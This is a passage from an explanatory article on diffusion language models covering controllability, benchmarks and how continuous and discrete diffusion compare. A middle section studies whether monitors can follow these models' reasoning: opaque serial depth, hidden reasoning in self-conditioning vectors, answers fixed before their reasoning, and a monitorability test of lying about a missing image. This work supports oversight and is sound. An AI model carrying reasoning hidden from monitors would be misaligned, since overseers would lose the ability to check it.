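| Temperature and top-k | Yes | Yes, but the filling order needs its own temperature | CDCD and Plaid could adjust their logits, but drew no tokens |
| Banning or favouring a token | Yes | Yes, and the program can fill restricted positions first | At the final choice of words; Plaid could also steer with gradients |
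| Guaranteed grammar | Yes, with an ordinary parser | Yes, with methods that handle gaps | No, though gradients could favour a structure |
| Red-green watermark | Yes | Yes, with predicted neighbours | Only at the final choice of words |
| Fixed words in the middle | Needs special training | Yes, directly | Yes, as Diffusion-LM showed |
| Classifier-free guidance | Yes | Yes, on probabilities | Yes, on vectors, as in SED |
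| Steering with a classifier | By reweighting tokens (FUDGE) or changing activations (PPLM) | By reweighting tokens, with gradients only as estimates | Yes, with small gradient steps on the text's own vectors |

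## Can an observer follow how a discrete diffusion model reaches its answer?

An observer can usually read what a discrete diffusion model has written at each step, but working out how one draft led to the next is harder, because many tokens can change at once and a token near the end of the text can affect one near the beginning. An autoregressive model's written reasoning often doubles as an explanation, because the model learned to reason from text in which people explained their reasoning. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, warn that a diffusion model's drafts may not provide such an explanation, even if every draft is readable.

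### What one step passes to the next

A plain masked model such as LLaDA passes only tokens and masks to its next step, while DiffusionGemma also passes a self-conditioning vector for each position. An uncertain position can therefore show a random word such as "copper" in the draft while its vector is mostly a mixture of "fish" and "help". DiffusionGemma builds these vectors from probabilities at a temperature that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the steps, so they lean increasingly towards the most likely tokens. The vectors start at zero in each new block, so only finished text passes from one block to the next.

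### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed opaque serial depth as a measure of how much a model can compute without an observer being able to read it. It is the length of the longest chain of operations between two readable points, where each operation needs the result of the one before. To calculate it, they break a network down into operations on at most two numbers. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because a program can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.

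The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer has a depth of 2 (a multiplication and an activation function), the second has 4 (a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation function), and the output has 3 (a multiplication and two rounds of addition), for a total of 9. Adding units to a layer adds little depth because they work in parallel.

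An autoregressive model writes a readable token after every pass, so its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass. For a diffusion model, the answer depends on whether the state between steps counts as readable. If it does, the chain ends after each step. If it doesn't, all the steps in a block form one long chain. Engels and colleagues calculated upper limits for both cases:

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
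|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, the model DiffusionGemma came from | 21,235 | 1× |
| DiffusionGemma, if the state is readable | 23,571 | 1.1× |
| DiffusionGemma, if the state is unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6× |

The last row assumes the worst case of 48 steps. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which cuts the figure to about a third, or nine to ten times Gemma 4's. The ratios are also approximate, because the calculator counts a sorting operation that exists only for efficiency. This is probably why it gives this version of Gemma 4 a greater depth than the larger 31-billion-parameter version (13,750).

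Researchers disagree about which row describes DiffusionGemma. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count a state as readable only if it consists of tokens whose meaning comes from training on human-made material. By this definition, LLaDA and Dream have readable states because they pass only tokens and masks between steps. DiffusionGemma's state is not readable because its vectors are not tokens, and nothing in the original training gave them a meaning that people would recognise.

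An advantage of this rule is that a developer can apply it before training a model. Engels and colleagues instead tested whether they could translate a trained model's vectors into words. Such a test seems to give better evidence about DiffusionGemma as Google released it. But researchers have to repeat the test for every new model, and Sheffield and colleagues expect translation to work less well as models grow.

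### Translating the vectors into words

Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors and checked whether DiffusionGemma got worse. In one version they kept the eight most probable tokens at each position, and in another, every token with a probability above 0.03. They left those tokens' probabilities unchanged and divided the remaining probability equally among all the others.

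Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, with probabilities of 0.60 for "fish", 0.35 for "help", and 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 for the other three. Applying the 0.03 threshold leaves "fish" and "help" unchanged and replaces each of the other three probabilities with their average, about 0.017. This erases any information the model had stored in the differences between those three.

DiffusionGemma did as well with either restriction as without it on a set of coding, mathematics and science benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on fine detail in the vectors for these tasks. But the remaining tokens kept their exact probabilities, which could carry information that a list of words would not. The restriction could also hurt performance on particular problems without changing the average, a possibility that Engels and colleagues leave open.

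To find out what the kept tokens were, they then had DiffusionGemma write up to 1,024 tokens for each of 800 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using all 48 steps per block. They counted a kept token as explained if it matched the final token at its own position or at one up to ten places away, or if its embedding was among the 50 closest to that of one of those final tokens.

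With the 0.03 threshold, this explained more than 85% of the kept tokens even in the first steps. Random tokens would almost never meet the definition, because it covers at most 21 × 51 = 1,071 of the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary, or 0.4%. Very common words such as "the" would meet it more easily. The vectors therefore mostly carry guesses about the text that DiffusionGemma is about to write.

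The top-eight version left many tokens unexplained, especially in late steps. By then the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token, and the other seven are probably noise. But Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out that such tokens carry hidden reasoning. The 0.03 threshold is more reassuring because it removes these tokens without reducing performance.

### Monitoring the finished text

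A developer may care less about vectors than about whether a second model, the monitor, can spot problems by reading the first one's output. Engels and colleagues tested this with a set of monitorability evaluations by Guan and others. In some, the researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, and the monitor has to work out from the response whether the hint changed the model's behaviour. In others, the problem can be solved only with certain known theorems, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model used one.

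DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally easy to monitor on the six of twelve datasets that allowed a comparison. On five of the other datasets, at least one of the models reacted too little to the hint or other change. The remaining dataset tests whether a model lies about having seen a missing image. DiffusionGemma never lied on it, so there was nothing to detect.

DiffusionGemma's reasoning was also shorter than Gemma 4's on every evaluation. Guan and others had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so the shorter reasoning should, if anything, have made DiffusionGemma look harder to monitor.

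A more serious limitation is that the responses ran over many blocks. A long response is autoregressive from block to block, so reasoning that continues into a new block has to pass through finished text. Nobody has tested whether reasoning is equally easy to monitor when it all fits into a single block of 256 tokens. The question will matter more if later models use larger blocks.

### Watching an answer change

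Engels and colleagues also followed how individual texts changed from step to step. In one case they asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to state the answer before the reasoning. The correct answer is 8, from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784.

At step 3, the model's predictions mixed two versions of the text, one with a two-digit answer, most likely 12, and one with a single-digit answer. The extra digit shifts every later word one position along. If the next word were "square", the position after the first digit would hold a mixture of "2" and "square", and later positions would be mixed in the same way.

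By step 4 the model had settled on a single-digit answer, and its top prediction was 9, which would be right if 400 itself counted. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to 8 with much higher confidence. Someone who read only the finished text would see the answer 8 followed by an explanation, and couldn't tell that the explanation came first.

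The more worrying part of this case is that the model holds two versions at once, because this resembles a search through several possible texts. An observer would see the candidates at each position but might struggle to tell which ones belong together. So far, the evidence only shows versions that differ in spacing. Engels and colleagues suspected that the model might also hold two texts with different meanings but found no convincing example.

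Another task was to write a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, where each term is the sum of the two before, but with the word "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. For example, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 would become 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold. DiffusionGemma often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later terms, and replaced it with "Gold" once those terms had stopped changing. The intermediate steps therefore show a necessary part of the calculation that the final text leaves out. Google's autoregressive Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do the task without written reasoning.

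Neither kind of revision is reliable. DiffusionGemma sometimes settled on a wrong answer before finishing the reasoning and could no longer change it, particularly if the correction would have shifted the rest of the text. In the other task, "Gold" sometimes remained the second or third choice and never replaced the 3.

These are selected cases, and Engels and colleagues don't know how common such behaviour is. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) measures the order of writing more broadly, across 600 generated texts. It compares when DiffusionGemma's program first accepted each token with the token's position, on a scale where 1 means strictly left to right and 0 means no relation. Prose, code, mathematics and factual answers scored between 0.43 and 0.60, while JSON scored −0.04.

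DiffusionGemma has a moderate tendency to write from left to right, except in highly structured text. But the program accepted 13 to 26 tokens per step in prose, code and mathematics, and the record gives no order for tokens accepted together. In 380 of the 600 texts, the program later rejected at least one token it had accepted. Asaria and colleagues describe a rejected token's position as masked again, although DiffusionGemma has no masks.

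### Answers that settle before the reasoning

If a model knows its answer before it has written any reasoning, the reasoning may be a justification added afterwards. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, looked for early answers in LLaDA, using the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They recorded when the model's top prediction first matched the correct answer:

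| Order of filling blanks | By a quarter of the steps | By half of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| Most confident first | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Most confident first, with "Answer:" added after the reasoning | 59.7% | 75.8% |

The 97% figure comes from filling blanks in random order, whereas LLaDA normally fills the most confident blanks first. The random set-up also treated the text as a single block of 256 tokens, while the confident one used blocks of 32. All the figures cover only responses that ended up correct, and they count the first match even if the prediction changed again afterwards, so they exaggerate how often LLaDA's prediction has settled.

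The answer can also become the top prediction for a blank before the program fills that blank. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, measured when each happens in LaViDa, a masked model that answers questions about images. On one benchmark, the top prediction stopped changing after 6.4 of 64 steps on average, and the program filled in the answer at step 23.7. When the prediction settled, 89% of the positions before the answer were still blank. That share was only 2% when the program used blocks of 8 tokens instead of one block of 128. Part of the difference comes from the measurement, because with short blocks an observer can't see a prediction for the answer until its block begins.

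In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) examined when a model fills in its answer, which later steps then have to work around. On harder mathematics problems with 512 positions available, LLaDA fixed its answer before at least half of the reasoning in 74% of responses. Typically, 77% of the reasoning positions were filled after the answer. This figure fell to 2% with 1,024 positions, and for Dream it was 2% even with 512. The difference may be because Dream began as an autoregressive model, but the two models also differ in other ways.

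On GSM8K, telling LLaDA to "think step by step" raised the share of early answers from 15.9% to 24.5% and lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%. When Yeom and colleagues let LLaDA fill only blanks within 16 positions of the leftmost one, accuracy with the same instruction rose to 83.2%.

To test whether early answers cause mistakes, the researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with one position reserved for the answer. In one condition, the program couldn't fill that position until about halfway through generation. In another, it delayed a reasoning token that would otherwise have appeared at about the same time as the answer.

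| Accuracy (%) | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 90.6 |
| Dream | 55.3 | 55.8 | 69.7 |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying another token did, so waiting for more reasoning would have corrected at least some early answers. However, reserving a position for the answer makes models answer unusually early, so the benefit may differ in ordinary writing.

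Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to print the answer before the reasoning. The relative drop in accuracy was up to 67% for Qwen, an autoregressive model, but at most 14% for LLaDA. LLaDA seemed to fill in the answer later when the problem was harder. Out of 256 steps, it filled in the answer to X + Y + Z at about step 10, the answer to (X + Y) × Z at step 63, and the answer to (X − Y × Z) × W at step 203.

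The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because LLaDA got only one problem of that type right. Waiting did not help when the model couldn't do the calculation. Dream lost more than LLaDA when the order was reversed, up to 46%.

The filling rule may explain both sets of results. A program that first fills the blanks where the model is most confident will write an easy answer early and leave a difficult one until the surrounding text has made it clearer. But the model can also become confident too soon and guess prematurely. An observer can't tell from the record whether an early answer was a premature guess or one that needed no written reasoning, since even an early answer may follow several complete passes through the network.

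An autoregressive model's answer is also sometimes fixed before the model finishes its reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models gave the same answer even after researchers replaced their reasoning with incorrect reasoning. But an autoregressive model writes its answer after the reasoning either way, so researchers need interventions or internal measurements to detect this. With a masked model, they can get part of the evidence from the ordinary record of when each blank was filled.

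### Looking inside a step

Drafts and probabilities show only the network's output at each step. To study its internal activations, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on LLaDA and Dream in *DLM-Scope*. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, here about 16,000. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name. A language model described each feature based on the tokens that activated it most, and a second model tested the description by using it to predict which new texts would activate the feature.

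Researchers can also use features to steer a model. Wang and colleagues added a feature's direction to the activations at every denoising step and measured how strongly the related concept appeared in the text. In the deepest layer they tested, this raised the concept score by 0.33 for Dream and 0.03 for Qwen, its autoregressive relative, but Qwen had the better overall score in one of the middle layers. Repeating the change over 30 steps also gives it more opportunities to affect a diffusion model's output.

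They also tracked the features at blank positions. When the program filled blanks in order of the network's confidence, highest first, the active features changed a lot early on and then stabilised. So the network's internal representation of a missing word can develop while the draft still shows only a mask.

Similar work on DiffusionGemma has barely begun. Engels and colleagues could translate the vectors between steps into tokens, but struggled to make the same technique work on the layers within a step.

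### What an observer has to log

The finished text is not enough to see most of these events, and different events need different records:

| To see | Log at every step |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer came before the reasoning | Which positions the program filled, accepted or rejected |
| When the answer settled | The top prediction at every position, including blanks |
| A 9 that became 8, or a 3 that became "Gold" | The top prediction at every position, including those already filled |
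| Two versions of a text held at once | Several candidates per position, with their probabilities |
| Anything else that DiffusionGemma passes on | The self-conditioning vectors, or the full probabilities behind them |

A log of the drafts alone would omit the predictions for a masked model's blanks and those behind DiffusionGemma's random words. A log should also mark positions whose block hasn't started, as Kim and Choi's did, so that nobody mistakes a missing prediction for a late one.

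With 12 steps and eight candidates per position, such a log contains 96 tokens for every token of finished text. Keeping only candidates with a probability above 0.03 would shorten it considerably, since most positions have a single likely candidate by the late steps. Even then, Engels and colleagues expect a monitor that reads the intermediate predictions to cost much more to run than one that reads only the final text, and they have not yet tested whether it would catch more.

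## Why did continuous diffusion return in 2026, and how well does it perform?

Continuous diffusion probably came back mainly because it could generate good text in very few steps, according to Dieleman's *Continuous diffusion language models*. A discrete model that draws many words in one step risks choosing words that don't fit together, such as "she sell", whereas a continuous model can in principle generate a whole coherent passage in one step.

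In *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this promise more thoroughly than any earlier work. They trained Nemotron-Labs-Sigma, a pair of NVIDIA models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and compared it with a masked model with the same network and training data. The two were about equal in quality. When Sigma wrote 32 tokens in four steps, it kept most of its accuracy in mathematics but less in coding.

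### Why a continuous path can be shortened

A masked model starts from the same row of masks every time, so all the variety in its output comes from sampling tokens, which it does independently at each position within a step. A continuous model instead starts from random noise, and its network receives the noise at all positions before it predicts anything. If no fresh noise is added later, the starting noise determines the whole text. A network that learned this relationship could turn noise into text in one call.

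Suppose a model should write "she sells" or "they sell" with equal probability, and each embedding is a single number: 1 for "she" and "sells", −1 for "they" and "sell". The starting noise is (0.9, −0.3). Pure noise contains no information about the text, so an ordinary denoiser predicts the average of the two sentences, (0, 0). One big step would end there, halfway between the words. Many small steps end at (1, 1), or "she sells", because the two noise numbers have a positive sum. A flow map is a network that learns to predict where the small steps lead. *Asynchronous Flow Map Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the jump from time s to time t, where 0 is pure noise and 1 is finished text:

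new vectors = (1 − t)/(1 − s) × current vectors + (t − s)/(1 − s) × prediction

For a jump from 0 to 0.5, the correct prediction in this example is about (0.4, 0.4). This moves the vectors to 0.5 × (0.9, −0.3) + 0.5 × (0.4, 0.4) = (0.65, 0.05). For a jump from 0 to 1, the first term disappears and the correct prediction is (1, 1), so the program produces "she sells" after one call.

Real text is much harder than this. Dieleman points out that a one-step model can capture all the links between words only in theory, because real networks have limited capacity. In practice, developers aim for a few steps. Training a model to need fewer steps is called step distillation. Dieleman adds that distillation also makes a diffusion model easier to fine-tune with rewards, which matters for turning it into a useful assistant.

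Continuous diffusion also returned partly because researchers developed flow maps for continuous data in 2025, and several groups then wanted to use them for language. It had also become easier to learn. Early explanations required differential equations or latent variable models, while recent ones mostly need only a straight line between data and noise.

### From hybrids to continuous models

The hybrids of 2025 kept discrete diffusion and added something continuous to it. Duo, the uniform-state model, uses the fact that Gaussian noise can produce the same kind of corruption as random token replacement. Adding Gaussian noise to a one-hot vector and keeping only the position of the largest number gives a token that is sometimes wrong. With a two-word vocabulary and noise of standard deviation 1, "cat" stays "cat" 76% of the time. The figure is the same for a uniform-state model that leaves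 each token alone with probability 0.52 and otherwise picks one of the two words at random. This link allowed Duo to apply a distillation method for continuous models to a discrete one.

CADD added continuous vectors to masked diffusion, so that information about a word fades gradually instead of vanishing when the word is masked. CCDD ran diffusion on tokens and vectors at the same time. The vectors can express more than tokens, and including the tokens means the model doesn't have to turn vectors back into words, which is difficult.

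Early in 2026, three papers applied flow maps to language: *Categorical Flow Maps*, *Flow Map Language Models* and *Discrete Flow Maps*. All three used one-hot vectors, which are simple but as long as the vocabulary. For Sigma, each position would need 131,072 numbers.

Other designs that spring used shorter vectors. CoBit writes each token as a string of bits, and 17 bits are enough for a vocabulary of that size. LDLM gives each token a vector that also depends on the words around it, and learns these vectors together with the denoiser. LangFlow, ELF and RePlaid appeared in the same few months.

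Most of these models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and many of the tests used text generated without a prompt. Larger continuous models existed before Sigma, including TESS 2, which began as a 7-billion-parameter autoregressive model. But Yang and colleagues believe Sigma is the first to be compared directly with a matched masked model on reasoning and code.

Two papers from October 2026 suggest that continuous models benefit from some design choices from discrete models. SemiCat, the hybrid with revealed tokens, scored 32.9% in the mathematics test by Davis and colleagues. Longer training, a better noise schedule and a sampler guided by the model's confidence then raised its score to 49.9%. The discrete models in that comparison had only the shorter training, so the higher score doesn't show that SemiCat is better.

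In *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026), results for one kind of continuous model varied by 25 points depending on the sampler. Samplers that repeatedly refined a draft of tokens did better than those that followed the continuous path. The refining samplers worked best when each step started from fresh noise, because vectors kept from earlier steps retain their noise and the model's early word choices.

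### How NVIDIA trained Sigma

Sigma follows Plaid and RePlaid closely, and its first two authors also led the work on RePlaid. Like them, it learns an embedding of 16 numbers for each token and uses a softmax average at each step, but it writes in blocks of 32 tokens. After the last step of a block, it picks the most probable token at each position.

The matched masked model is Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, which also generates text in blocks. Both began as autoregressive models. Sigma started from a model already trained on a trillion tokens, then trained on over 300 billion more to predict the next token and denoise blocks at the same time. This additional training took about 19,200 hours of computing on NVIDIA GB200 chips for the 8B model.

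Starting from autoregressive weights makes it harder to judge how well continuous diffusion performs on its own. In a 3B trial, a model that started this way learned faster and ended with a lower loss than one trained from scratch. But Sigma's perplexity was close to the masked model's either way, so the starting weights probably don't explain why the two perform similarly.

Sigma's embeddings also showed a mild form of embedding collapse. They could vary in 16 directions, but over 90% of the variation was in five. Many tokens were therefore close together, so a small error could turn one into another. Yang and colleagues added a penalty that spreads the embeddings evenly over a sphere and another that pushes very close pairs apart. Perplexity hardly changed, but generation with few steps improved. With eight steps per block, the 8B model's average score on six tests rose from 46.1 to 61.5.

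*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (November 2026) identifies another weakness in this kind of training. A squared-error loss is the same for different sets of probabilities that give the same average embedding. Sigma compresses 131,072 probabilities into 16 numbers, so there must be many such cases. Its training avoids the problem for about one block in ten, where the program adds almost no noise and trains the probabilities directly.

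### The base models

The table compares the 8B models before instruction tuning. Minerva Math is a second set of math problems, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ check the Python solutions with stricter tests. The Sigma columns give the number of denoising steps per block of 32 tokens, and "distilled" refers to versions that Yang and colleagues trained to need fewer steps.

| Accuracy (%) | Masked model | Sigma, 256 steps | Sigma, 32 steps | Distilled, 8 steps | Distilled, 4 steps |
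|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.3 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| Minerva Math | 65.2 | 66.7 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 65.1 |
| HumanEval | 62.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 60.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 57.3 | 60.6 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 57.0 |
| MBPP | 67.0 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 58.2 | 55.1 |
| MBPP+ | 81.8 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 72.8 | 72.6 |
| Average | 70.2 | 71.2 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 66.2 |

Sigma's best average in the main comparison is 71.2, one point above the masked model's. The 3B models are similarly close, at 65.6 and 64.7. These leads are too small to mean much. Sigma scores higher on HumanEval but lower on MBPP, and the HumanEval gap is about four of 164 problems. Yang and colleagues also chose Sigma's two output-sharpening settings using scores on some of the same tests. They gave the masked model a smaller advantage of the same kind by reporting the better result from two confidence thresholds on each test.

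Sigma's average of 71.2 also took a lot of computation. It used 256 steps and one final call to write 32 tokens, or about eight calls per token, while an autoregressive model needs one call per token. The masked model needs at most 32 calls per block, since it fills at least one blank each time. With 32 steps, Sigma's average drops to 70.2, the same as the masked model's, so neither kind of model has a clear advantage at a similar number of calls.

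Sigma scores slightly lower than the masked model on tests that compare the probabilities of given answers. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the 8B version of Sigma without the embedding penalties averaged 72.3%, and the masked model averaged 73.0%. For Sigma, Yang and colleagues could compare only a bound on each answer's likelihood, which they estimated from 136 noisy copies of the answer, whereas the masked model's probabilities for single-letter answers are exact.

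One of Yang and colleagues' improvements makes Sigma more like an autoregressive model. After denoising a block of 32 tokens, Sigma keeps only the first eight and starts again from fresh noise just after them. This raised the average score of the 3B version without the embedding penalties from 64.3 to 67.0, with the same number of steps per finished token. The gain at 8B was under one point.

### Four steps instead of 256

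Without distillation, the 8B Sigma's average falls to 61.5 with eight steps per block and 35.7 with four. Yang and colleagues therefore trained faster versions by distribution matching, a method from image generation. The original model, the teacher, first generated about 262,000 blocks of text at its best setting of 256 steps. A copy, the student, then learned to produce similar text in a few steps.

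Training uses two more denoisers, one trained on the teacher's text and the other on the student's. Both receive the same noised sample of the student's text. Suppose "cat" has the embedding (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1). If the denoiser trained on the teacher's text predicts (0.7, 0.3) at one position and the other predicts (0.9, 0.1), the student must be generating "cat" too often in such contexts. Training then moves the student's output slightly in the direction of the difference, (−0.2, 0.2), which is away from "cat" and toward "dog". This correction is possible because the student's output is a vector, whereas a token that a discrete model has already sampled can't move slightly toward another.

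The distilled 8B model averages 67.9 with eight steps and 66.2 with four. Four steps per 32-token block means eight tokens per call. With two steps, the average falls to 50.4, so Sigma is still some way from writing a good block in one step.

The abstract calls the loss of accuracy negligible at four steps for mathematics and eight for coding. That is fair for mathematics, where scores fall by less than two points. In coding, the HumanEval score falls by 1.5 points at eight steps, but the MBPP score falls by 7.6. Yang and colleagues write that the 3B model's MBPP score stays within 3% of the 256-step result, but their table shows a drop from 58.0 to 49.0.

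The faster student models seem to keep the variety of their teacher's answers. This was a concern because a student can learn to write a few good answers and lose the rest. On MBPP, Yang and colleagues gave the 3B models up to 256 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. The eight-step student caught up with its teacher by 32 attempts, and the four-step student did so by 256.

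These results support the argument that continuous models can be distilled to sample in a few steps. They don't show that masked models can't be, because the comparison includes no masked model distilled to the same number of steps.

### Drafting and checking

Sigma can also use diffusion to speed up its autoregressive mode. The diffusion part drafts 32 tokens from noise in one call, then the autoregressive part checks them in another. The program keeps the tokens before the first one that the autoregressive part would not have generated, adds one token from that part, and starts a new draft. The resulting text is essentially the same as the autoregressive mode would have written alone.

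For this, Yang and colleagues trained the distilled model further so that its drafts would match the autoregressive part more often. The masked model can also draft this way. The table gives the results for the 8B models on one GB200 chip with one request at a time. Each speed-up is relative to the same model's ordinary autoregressive speed.

| | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft tokens kept, masked model | 8.8 | 6.1 | 8.4 |
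| Draft tokens kept, Sigma | 11.7 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| Speed-up, masked model | 3.50× | 2.51× | 3.11× |
| Speed-up, Sigma | 4.20× | 2.72× | 3.47× |
| Tokens per second, masked model | 865 | 652 | 750 |
| Tokens per second, Sigma | 931 | 620 | 762 |
| Accuracy (%), masked model | 88.8 | 61.6 | 66.2 |
| Accuracy (%), Sigma | 86.4 | 57.3 | 63.8 |

Sigma's drafts are clearly better, and its average speed-up is 3.46, compared with 3.04 for the masked model. But a user would hardly notice the difference, because the masked model's software already runs ordinary autoregressive generation about 12% faster. Measured in tokens per second, Sigma is faster on GSM8K, slower on HumanEval and nearly level on MBPP. The 3B models are also close, with the masked model slightly faster on two of the three tests.

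Sigma's answers are less accurate here because they come from its autoregressive mode, which the diffusion training seems to have weakened. In that mode, the 8B Sigma averages 67.5 on the six base tests, compared with 69.8 for the model it started from.

### After instruction tuning

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Sigma on about 848,000 conversations, the same data that NVIDIA had used for the masked model. They write in their conclusion that Sigma outperforms masked models of the same size after this stage as well. At 3B it does, by 53.3 to 52.9 on average. At 8B it doesn't:

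| Accuracy (%), 8B models | Masked model, by diffusion | Sigma, by diffusion | Masked model, one token at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.6 | 78.4 | 88.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 17.0 | 33.3 |
| HumanEval | 83.5 | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, C++ | 21.2 | 20.1 | 28.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 33.3 | 42.4 | 44.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 77.2 | 68.7 |
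| Average of all ten tests | 59.9 | 59.1 | 63.6 |

The abstract lists MATH-500 and AIME among the tests that Sigma wins after fine-tuning, yet the 8B model is furthest behind on these tests. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so a gap of about 6.5 points is only two problems, but MATH-500 has 500. Sigma's large lead on GPQA is also hard to interpret, because the masked model scores 11 points higher on that test when it generates one token at a time. Its lower score with diffusion may therefore come from the generation method rather than a lack of knowledge.

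Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues describe the fine-tuned models as "on par", which fits their tables better. The last column suggests that choosing between masks and Gaussian noise matters less than choosing between diffusion and autoregression, since the masked model in its autoregressive mode beats both kinds of diffusion by about four points.

### What discrete models still have in their favour

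Discrete diffusion has been shown to work at a larger scale than continuous diffusion. The larger Sigma model has 8.5 billion parameters, about a third as many as DiffusionGemma and less than a tenth as many as the largest LLaDA model. Mercury, a discrete model, has had paying users since 2025. Sigma also hasn't been trained with reinforcement learning, which gave DiffusionGemma much of its speed and quality. Yang and colleagues think Sigma is well suited to reinforcement learning but leave it for future work.

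Good sampling also takes less compute, at least without distillation. DiffusionGemma averages about 20 tokens per call, compared with four to eight for the distilled Sigma. This shows that a discrete model can draw many tokens at once and still do well if it can revise them afterwards. It doesn't show that random tokens are better than Gaussian noise, because the two models also differ in size, block length and training.

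Discrete models also have distillation methods. Dieleman names discrete moment matching distillation (D-MMD) and inverse-distilled diffusion language models (IDLM), which both adapt ideas from continuous diffusion. He thinks step distillation is harder for discrete models because drawing tokens independently sets a limit that is complicated, but not impossible, to get around.

One method, Posterior Refinement, gets around that limit by filling in masks as usual but using a continuous model to choose the words at each step. Words filled in together can then depend on each other, while the text between steps still consists of tokens and masks. A flow map can reduce the continuous model's own process to very few steps.

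## What do the new continuous models let a user see and control?

LangFlow and Sigma compute probabilities for every word in the vocabulary at every step, as CDCD and Plaid did. ELF, another continuous model from the spring of 2026, predicts only vectors until its last step. None of the three draws a word while denoising. Sigma has two settings that let a user make its output more or less focused, but control over individual words is much less developed. Both ELF and LangFlow use too few rare words.

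### What each model computes along the way

ELF represents text with embeddings from T5, an earlier language model. Its network has one output for clean vectors, which ELF uses at each of about 32 steps, and another for word probabilities, which it normally uses only once, at the end.

Anyone with ELF's weights can call the second output earlier. Yang and Pan (2026) did this in *GRAFT* and watched sentences form. The frame of the sentence appeared about a fifth of the way from noise to text, and most later edits changed names. One name went from "Pierre" to "Ryan" to "John". Another passed through "Plenko", "Rocelli" and "Navelli" and ended as "Specto". These drafts are a by-product, though, because ELF's next step receives the vectors, not the words.

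At each of 256 steps, LangFlow moves the noisy vectors toward the probability-weighted average of the word embeddings, as CDCD does. After the last step, it takes the most probable token at each position. It never adds fresh noise, so someone who saves the starting noise can later regenerate the text and every intermediate distribution.

*LangFlow* also gives a likelihood bound for this kind of generation. To compute it, the program adds a little noise to a text's embeddings and runs generation backwards to pure noise. It then combines how typical that noise is, how probable the correct words are at the end of generation, and how much the path stretches or squeezes the space around it. The bound applies to a version that samples the final tokens from their probabilities, not to the usual version, which takes the most probable tokens.

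Sigma's distributions can show when each word settled. Yang and colleagues counted a position as settled once its top prediction matched the final token and stayed at 90% probability or more until the end. Positions settled in a less strictly left-to-right order than in a masked model that fills its most confident blanks first. Sigma passes only finished tokens from one block to the next, so reasoning that spans several blocks has to go through readable text.

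### The missing rare words

Yang and Pan generated 1,000 unprompted texts from each of three sizes of ELF and compared them with 1,000 web documents. ELF had trained on these documents, although Yang and Pan call them held-out. The table shows the percentage of words in each frequency range.

| Occurrences per million words of English | ELF, 105M parameters | ELF, 342M | ELF, 652M | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
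| Over 10 | 94.48 | 92.90 | 91.79 | 87.85 |
| 1 to 10 | 3.14 | 4.93 | 5.82 | 8.12 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 2.51 |
| Under 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Not in the dictionary | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 0.66 |

The largest ELF model uses the rarest words at 0.30 times the human rate, and the smaller ones do about as badly. Larger models do use moderately rare words more often, but the two larger models also ran with 64 steps instead of 32, so size may not be the only reason.

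ELF often produces a made-up word where a rare one belongs. One of its news summaries begins "New Barcelona president Neyll has resigned". In a set of such summaries, 3.5% of the names appeared neither in the article nor in the dictionary, compared with 0.8% in summaries written by people. Translation was largely unaffected, because the model can carry rare words over from the source.

Changing the sampler settings doesn't bring ELF's use of rare words up to the human level. Words with fewer than 10 occurrences per million make up 11.5% of the human text. They made up between 3.8% and 7.4% of ELF's text, depending on the model size, the number of steps, the guidance and the temperature. Changing only the decoding rule moved GPT-2's share from 0%, when it always took the most probable token, to 14.6%, when it sampled from the full distribution.

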